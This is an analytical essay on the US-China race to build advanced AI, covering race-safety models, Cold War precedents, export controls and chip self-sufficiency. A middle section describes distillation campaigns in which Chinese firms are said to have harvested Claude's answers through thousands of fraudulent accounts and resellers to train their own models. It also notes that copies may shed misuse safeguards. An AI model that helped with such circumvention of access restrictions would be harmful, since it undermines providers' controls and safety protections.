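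*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams, which could be companies or states, racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster). When µ is large, capability matters much more than skipping precautions.

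Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

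s = µ/(en)

and if µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. People seem to do this too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants developed AI less safely when they fell behind. In the model, though, a weak team's risk-taking seldom decides the race, because a weak team wins only when all the others are weak as well.

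If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader sets s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its margin over the runner-up. At that level the runner-up gains nothing by taking more risks to overtake. A strong team with another strong team just behind it cuts corners, which it would not have done if it had not known the others' capabilities. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

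| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When two teams are bitter rivals, the danger grows as they know more. As skill becomes more important (as µ rises), the danger falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ if each team knows only its own skill, but only 1/µ if both know everything. Armstrong and colleagues note an exception. When enmity is low and skill matters less, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge because weak teams can see when a gamble is pointless.

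In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the state with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The two states still have capabilities and safety levels, and only the winner's safety matters, but a higher score now only improves a state's chance of winning. That chance follows the same curve as in Roussel and colleagues' model, with a number m in place of 1/σ. Emery-Xu and colleagues call m the "decisiveness" of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if m = 2 and 88 per cent if m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

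More luck again makes cutting corners less rewarding, so the danger usually falls. It falls fastest when capabilities are public, because the danger then comes from near-equal rivals, and luck removes most of their reason to compete for a small edge. With µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge above m = 6 and less dangerous below it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, since each gets less of the benefit of its own care.

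The two papers agree that enmity makes a race more dangerous and that states are safest when they don't know even their own capability. They disagree about disclosure. Emery-Xu and colleagues favour openness early in a technology's life, when nobody can tell which research will pay off, and see more of a case for secrecy near the end. They say decisiveness is high when a new technology improves on an existing one and developers are sure of rapid progress. That description fits AI in 2026 better than in 2023, when they treated talk of imminent human-level AI as media hype. If so, AI has moved towards the conditions in which Armstrong and colleagues' warning applies.

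In both models, each state also chooses its safety level only once, so no state can use information to enforce a bargain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is high enough, the firms can sustain "pacing", in which the leader stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. Knowing that a rival is close can tempt a state to cut corners on safety, but two states that want to hold back together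 need to know each other's progress.

### Racing a rival who isn't racing

In all of these models, states are uncertain but don't hold badly mistaken beliefs. Real governments have sometimes misjudged a rival badly, and two American weapons programmes show the consequences.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany was interested in uranium. Estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb then ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast how long the work would take, and spending rose steeply. Emery-Xu and colleagues estimate that by 1944 the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, took 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP.

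Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 its army gave up hope of a bomb in time for the war, and the work stayed small. American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 that showed this. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left at the end of that year because the German danger had passed, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

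The project didn't become more careful when its rival dropped out. One of its physicists, Edward Teller, had feared that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations made this look very unlikely, but he and some colleagues still worried about it until after the test. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, who found that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". (Emery-Xu and colleagues place the remark in a letter to Roosevelt, who had died two years earlier.)

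Fear of Germany helped to start the US atomic bomb programme, but by 1944 the United States had other reasons to continue. It was still at war with Japan, it had already spent most of the money, and a bomb could give it power over the Soviet Union after the war. Reassuring news about a rival may therefore have to come early to affect a programme, before the government has other reasons to continue. This happened in wartime, though, so it is weaker evidence of what a government at peace would do.

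The "missile gap" arose in peacetime. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When better intelligence arrived in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

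Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union to private information. Khrushchev hoped that the United States would give up the race and make concessions if it was convinced it was far behind. But he offered no proof, and a state that only suspects it is behind has reason to gamble on staying in the race. They suggest that the Soviet Union could have prevented the race by credibly revealing what it had. But a government bluffing from weakness is unlikely to reveal that it has only four missiles.

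The dates raise a larger problem for their account. The American force grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 between 1961 and 1965, so nearly all of the growth came after Washington had learned the truth. Missiles take years to build, and by then the programmes had contractors and supporters in Congress, so correcting the mistake did not reverse its effects. Around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles, and the gap Americans had feared eventually appeared. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The sequence fits that argument, although the Soviet leadership had other reasons to build, including its retreat over Cuba in 1962.

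Secrecy also kept South Africa from setting off a race when it built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate a model, and there are too few to test it. But in both American cases, the rival was doing much less than feared and had no effective way to show it, and by the time the truth came out it made little difference to the American programme.

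AI is easier to observe than a missile force in one respect, because companies sell or publish their models and outsiders can test them within days. But a released model reflects what a company could do some months ago, and outsiders can't tell from it what the company is testing internally or whether its government is trying to reach AGI first.

### How technology reaches a follower

American, German and Soviet physicists at first published important results on nuclear fission in open journals, but the Americans began to hold theirs back around 1940, when a bomb started to look feasible. Leading American AI companies have likewise become more secretive, while Chinese companies publish more. For example, according to The Decoder, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 with a technical report on a design that the company claims gets 2.5 times more intelligence from each unit of compute.

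Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, open release now carries a good deal of technology from the follower, China, to the leader, the United States. It also lets Chinese companies build on each other's work and so get more out of scarce compute, as Prensa Libre explains. Americans benefit too, and in July 2026 dozens of start-ups asked the Trump administration to be cautious about banning foreign models, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged it to let American firms use them.

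People carry know-how that papers leave out. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Spies can obtain what companies never release. Espionage probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, according to research that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A thief who obtained a model's weights would have the whole model at once. It is hard to say how much hiring and espionage have shortened China's lag, because neither leaves much public evidence.

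Distillation leaves traces because the copying firm has to use the other firm's service. The copying firm can collect ordinary answers from the stronger model to train its weaker one. It can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers, or to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer so that the weaker model can learn the steps.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that used these techniques against its Claude models. By its count, Chinese companies held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. It says it identified the companies from internet addresses and other technical records,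 some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that month, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries.

In April 2026 the White House made the charge too, accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA named six companies: Anthropic's three, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They said it had begun by late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. At the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of widespread copying, according to Ruberry's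 *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

China's commerce ministry called the September charges "groundless". Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-linked Global Times, reported that the ministry also said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry was thus both denying the charge and defending the conduct as normal. In July Beijing had itself accused American companies of training on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment on the September advisory, The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reported.

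In July American officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes researchers who said that the officials had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

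Xian's reply rules out the charge that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5 from start to finish. Moonshot could still have used earlier Claude models, or used Fable 5 in the last stage of training. Two weeks would be enough time to copy something. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Copying on the reported scale can't supply most of a base model's general knowledge. If each exchange runs to 1,000 words, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 150 million words and MiniMax's 13 million come to 13 billion, while developers train base models on trillions. The copied text can matter much more in later training, when developers use smaller sets of good examples to teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted these abilities.

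K3's results suggest that its abilities were partly copied. The Decoder notes that it came close to the best Western models on popular tests but lagged far behind in mathematics and cyber operations, a pattern that could come from distillation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks copying clearly explains some of the model's performance but nowhere near all of it, since K3 does about as well as its size would predict and fits the existing trend for Chinese models.

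The evidence that Chinese companies harvested answers from American models is strong, though most of it comes from their competitors and the American government. Anthropic, one of those competitors, supports export controls, and it published totals without the records behind them. The claim that this practice, known as distillation, is the core of these companies' progress goes well beyond the public evidence.

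### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. On mathematics and programming tests it came close to o1, a similar model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its methods. It had earlier estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, a tiny sum by American standards. A week after R1's release Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. According to Just Security, many people called the release a Sputnik moment.

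R1 showed that a Chinese company could match a new kind of American model within months, and anyone could download the model to check. Many Americans went further and concluded that their country had lost its lead, that frontier AI had become cheap, and that limits on chip sales to China had failed.

The cost figure was the easiest of these to correct. It covered only the rental price of the chips for one training run and excluded all earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek had stated in its own report on V3. As for the lead, DeepSeek was still about eight months behind in CAISI's 2026 tests.

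OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and collected its models' answers. Just Security concludes from such disclosures that DeepSeek's efficiency did not come from engineering alone. Anthropic argues that outsiders mistook progress made by copying for proof that export controls don't work.

This correction can also go too far. DeepSeek accounts for the smallest of Anthropic's three totals, and Anthropic doesn't say any of those exchanges happened before R1. Other researchers soon reproduced parts of R1's training method from the published paper, so DeepSeek's engineering was real. Copying probably helped DeepSeek, but nobody has shown by how much.

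DeepSeek's R1 resembles Sputnik in a way that many people who compared the two did not intend. Both were real achievements, but in each case Americans drew conclusions about a rival's overall strength from one impressive product, which was much weaker evidence than they thought.

### If the leader slows, does the follower?

Opponents of a slowdown assume that China would carry on at its present speed while the United States waited. If Chinese companies depend on American advances, that assumption is wrong, because they would have less and less to copy. A rough sum shows how much depends on this. Let the leader advance at a pace g, where 1 is the present speed of the frontier. The follower advances at a pace u through its own research, and each month it also copies a fraction κ of whatever gap remains. The gap G, in months of progress at today's speed, then changes according to

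dG/dt = g − u − κG

and settles at (g − u)/κ. For each value of u in the table, κ is set to produce a gap of seven months, which is about what China's lag is now. The last column gives the time until the follower draws level with a leader that stops completely.

| Follower's own pace, u | Share of gap copied each month, κ | Months until it draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 2.9% | 8 |
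| 0.4 | 8.6% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 18 |

If the leader stops, a fully independent follower catches up in seven months and then advances the frontier at its old speed. A follower that relies heavily on copying takes a year and a half to catch up, and the frontier then moves at only a tenth of its old speed. If the leader halves its pace instead, a follower with u = 0.4 never catches up, although the gap shrinks to little more than a month. A more independent follower, with u = 0.8, overtakes the leader after about 18 months.

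Nobody knows the value of u. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests heavy reliance on copying, as does an estimate cited by 80,000 Hours that China's compute alone would leave it 13 months behind. K3's place on the existing trend and the methods Chinese companies have published suggest more independence. Even if u is low today, a follower could raise it during a long American pause, when there would be less to copy, by moving staff and chips into its own research.

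A smaller gap between leader and follower could itself make both less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader's safety level is its capability lead divided by the enmity between the teams (Δ/e), so a follower that narrows the gap by copying lowers that level. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, finds that a moderately hostile follower holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Anthropic also says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse, such as help with biological weapons.

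Amodei's proposal to slow the frontier includes a crackdown on distillation and tighter export controls, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times. In the calculation above, halving κ for a follower with u = 0.4 would eventually double the lead to 14 months, and the follower would need 21 months instead of 11 to catch up with a leader that stopped. But Beijing regards such measures as containment, and they give Chinese companies a stronger reason to become independent. Keeping the best models unreleased is the surest way to stop distillation, but it would also hide American progress from China, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

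A leader could also trade some of its technical discoveries for a follower's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower agrees, in return for such discoveries, not to pursue one kind of technology. The offer is less attractive to a follower that can already copy much of what it wants without permission.

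## Export controls and the responses they provoke

A leader can also protect its lead by holding the follower back. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced compute away from China with export controls, which legally limit the sale of chips, equipment or technology to named countries or firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. They also cover many goods made abroad with American technology. China has responded by building up its own chip industry and by restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need.

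### Where the controls bite

China is much weaker at manufacturing AI chips than at designing them. Nvidia and AMD, both American, lead in design, but Huawei and Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head also design usable AI processors. A ban on Nvidia's best chips therefore hurts Chinese buyers without stopping Chinese designers, whose main difficulty is getting their chips made.

Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light, is the hardest stage of chipmaking to replace. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has not let ASML ship any to China. Chinese factories have to expose each layer several times on older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips.

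Export controls limit chip fabrication in China. SMIC, the state-backed foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has little capacity, expands slowly and can't produce the most advanced generations of chips, largely because it struggles to buy the best tools, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. American rules also stop foreign foundries, above all Taiwan's TSMC, from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Since November 2026, foundries and packaging firms have needed a licence to transfer such chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Even Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The licence requirement makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front.

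AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 units it makes are usable.

Cloud access was the weakest point in the controls until late 2026. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could legally rent time on one in Singapore or Malaysia.

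### Four years of moves and countermoves

The October 2022 rules barred sales to China of the fastest AI chips and of equipment for making advanced ones. Consultant Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, says the rules dragged Japan and the Netherlands, both home to important toolmakers, into the dispute against their will. Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips made for the Chinese market, which kept them just within the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on some of these chips. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security widened the rules to close loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was poor at training models but good at running them.

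China's countermeasures began with minerals. In July 2023 it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences. In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and a day later China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

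In 2025 the chip dispute became entangled with a trade war. In April Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China. That month China placed export controls on seven rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets, but VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) links this move to President Trump's tariffs. In the summer Trump allowed H20 sales again in return for a share of the revenue, and Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

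The clearest exchange came that autumn, when the United States extended its restrictions in September to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China answered in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments then shelved their measures under a truce, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts. The American suspension, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), was to last until 9 November 2026. Washington was unwilling to keep the extended restrictions in force once American manufacturers faced losing their rare earth supplies.

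In January 2026 the administration loosened its rules again when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers had to show that the United States had enough supply, submit chips for testing by a third party in America and guard against remote use by others. Beijing still effectively blocks imports, though many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

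China has also drafted its own AI export controls. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the October 2026 draft covers 23 AI technologies, including chip designs and the weights of some models with at least 2 trillion parameters. The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public. The commerce ministry cited misuse and loss of human control as its reasons, while an analyst quoted in KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* saw the controls as a response to Western restrictions.

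### The November 2026 rule

BIS had already been trying to stop Chinese companies from getting chips abroad. In May 2026 it confirmed that their foreign subsidiaries had needed licences for advanced chips since November 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others. Ryan Fedasiuk, a supporter of the controls interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, says the White House stated that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

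The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of similar speed, nearly three times the limit.

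Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes how BIS tried to prevent evasion. The rule counts linked data centres as one and also covers an intermediary that trains a model for a Chinese company. Sellers must treat a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a warning sign. Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences too, unless the customer is American and the exporter files monthly reports. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt from the data-centre rule. Operators that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

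In the mid-2000s, Commerce Department lawyers concluded that the department had no authority over computing power provided abroad, Fedasiuk says. Nothing China did in November explains why the government claimed that authority now. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned amid a scandal over his links to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping to divert chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Huang returned to his post on 23 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule after a dispute with the Commerce Department over Megaspeed, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*.

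China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule violated understandings between the two presidents, but it had not announced any by early December. On 24 November it extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. Its ban on sales to American military users stayed in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

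Beijing had good reasons to wait. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that it still sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero calls Trump "Xi's best option" and advises China to hold off on renewed rare-earth controls, which would wreck the trade truce. The truce expires on 10 January, and the licence deadline comes five weeks later, so China may still retaliate once the rule starts to reduce its computing power.

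### Have the controls slowed China?

Export controls have made it harder for China to get compute, but large amounts still reach it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that rented foreign capacity makes up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. More than two-fifths of the supply therefore comes through channels that the controls don't cover or have failed to close. Estimates of smuggling are inevitably rough, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

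The institute's forecasts allow a rough estimate of the November rule's possible effect. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) reports forecasts that China would have compute equal to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2026 and add the equivalent of another 1.3 million in 2027, with about half of that addition rented abroad. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that rented capacity would then be a third of the total. The table gives the estimate, assuming that China doesn't replace the compute it loses and that its compute would otherwise have grown steadily through the year.

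| Effect of the rule | China's compute at end of 2027 (millions of H100 equivalents) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | None |
| Blocks half of new renting | 2.7 | 3 months |
| Blocks all new renting | 2.35 | 6 months |
| Ends all renting | 2.0 | 9 months |

These delays are in compute, and Chinese models might be delayed by less. Chinese companies could rent chips through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan, use the H200s in Hong Kong, or get more out of each chip.

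Chinese developers say that chips hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In late 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Executives may want an outside cause to blame, but telling investors about a shortage also hurts a company, so these statements deserve some weight.

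The reports of delayed models are harder to interpret. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, planned for November, was behind schedule and could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can hardly have caused all of that delay, since it took effect only in mid-November and gave existing operators three months to comply. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that American companies' measures against distillation would hurt sooner, because they affect the later stages of training. A shortage of compute would mainly affect pretraining, the large first stage that gives a new model its basic abilities. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute.

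Small companies are the most exposed to chip shortages. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are thought to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and they have other income. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and need new models to attract investment. Shortages also give researchers less freedom to try out ideas, which can lead them to work outside China. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. Higher American salaries also help to explain this.

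Critics of the controls can point to the gap between the two countries' best models, which has averaged about seven months since 2023. They can argue that four years of restrictions should have widened it if chips matter so much. Supporters reply that the controls have leaked and that the gap would have shrunk without them. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in 2025 that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. His company, Anthropic, credits them with protecting the democracies' lead in compute, although American companies' enormous spending would have produced much of that lead anyway. People and companies on both sides have commercial interests in the question. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, Nvidia wants to sell to them, and Triolo advises companies that do business in China.

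Recent Chinese models don't show that China can do without American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China. Chan thinks the real test will be how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform.

### Did they spur self-sufficiency?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and a year later its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, the year Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI processor. The United States was already restricting Huawei by then, so some of the later effort may have been a response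 to American pressure, though the original ambition was not.

China spent more on its chip industry after 2022. Its third chip fund, launched in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, is about as large as the first two combined. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Companies that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker hardware and less mature software, but once they couldn't rely on Nvidia, they had to help improve Huawei's products. Z.ai and DeepSeek now work with Huawei on systems for training models. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors reached a fifth in 2025, about double its 2023 share, according to the broker Everbright Securities.

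The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. A share can rise that much without any increase in domestic production if foreign supply falls. For example, if China bought 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones, and the foreign supply then fell to 4, the domestic share would rise to 91 per cent while the total fell by more than half.

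Output figures are less impressive. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though he had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Huawei has since said its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. This may reflect a stronger push to replace foreign chips, but it doesn't show how many working chips SMIC can deliver.

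A ban on selling chips to China encourages domestic substitutes by giving Chinese manufacturers a protected market, whereas a ban on selling lithography machines makes it harder for them to supply that market. This may be why Beijing objects so strongly to the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Lee told CNA that such measures would probably be "a pretty big red line" for China.

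Huang has argued that selling more Nvidia chips to China would benefit the United States. A common argument for such sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The H200 was a partial test of this idea. Washington loosened its controls on the chip in 2026, but Beijing kept it out. China may have wanted self-sufficiency all along, or earlier controls may have convinced it that American supplies were unreliable. Either way, loosening the controls did not stop China from replacing American chips.

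The evidence therefore supports both claims, but over different periods. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, while China's AI industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. The short-run delay matters most if decisive AI arrives within two or three years. If it takes ten, the United States may have given up its hold over Chinese compute for a temporary lead.

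### Why restraint looks like containment

Chinese policymakers who say that chip restrictions are already slowing them down have reason to distrust American proposals to slow AI together. Amodei gave them another reason in his September 2026 essay, which called for slower frontier AI development. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He wanted a crackdown on smuggling and remote access as well. To a Chinese reader, the plan would force Chinese companies to slow down, while American companies would do so for safety.

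China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, called American executives' proposals to slow AI development a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* (The Straits Times). *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* (The Insider) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that some countries use "national security" as a cover for denying others advanced technology. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) saw no real difference between Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused, because they thought both wanted to contain China.

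The government and the media it controls made these statements, and they may have exaggerated Chinese suspicion for effect. But they didn't deny the danger. On the day China Daily published its editorial, a Chinese standards body warned in a safety framework that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. Amodei had given the same reason for caution, but Beijing objected to a plan in which the United States would keep its lead.

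Triolo goes further and says that the controls block any international system for AI safety, since such a system can't work without China. But in autumn 2026, with the controls still in force, the US and Chinese governments were making progress on safety talks and on a way to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. Neither side falls behind by reporting an accident, while a joint slowdown would keep the trailing country behind for as long as it lasted, and further behind if controls had already widened the gap.

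In autumn 2025, Washington set aside a restriction in return for rare earths, which suggests that controls can also be used in bargaining. It could in principle offer chips in return for verified restraint, but that would be hard to combine with a strategy of keeping China as far behind as possible.

### Does a larger lead buy time?

The American reply is that a leader with no margin can't be careful without falling behind. Qian quotes Amodei as wanting the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". Suppose controls widen a seven-month lead to ten months and China continues at full speed. American developers could then stop for three months longer than before, or work at half speed for six months longer, without losing first place, and use the time for testing.

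Restricting access to chips is the obvious way to widen the lead over China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

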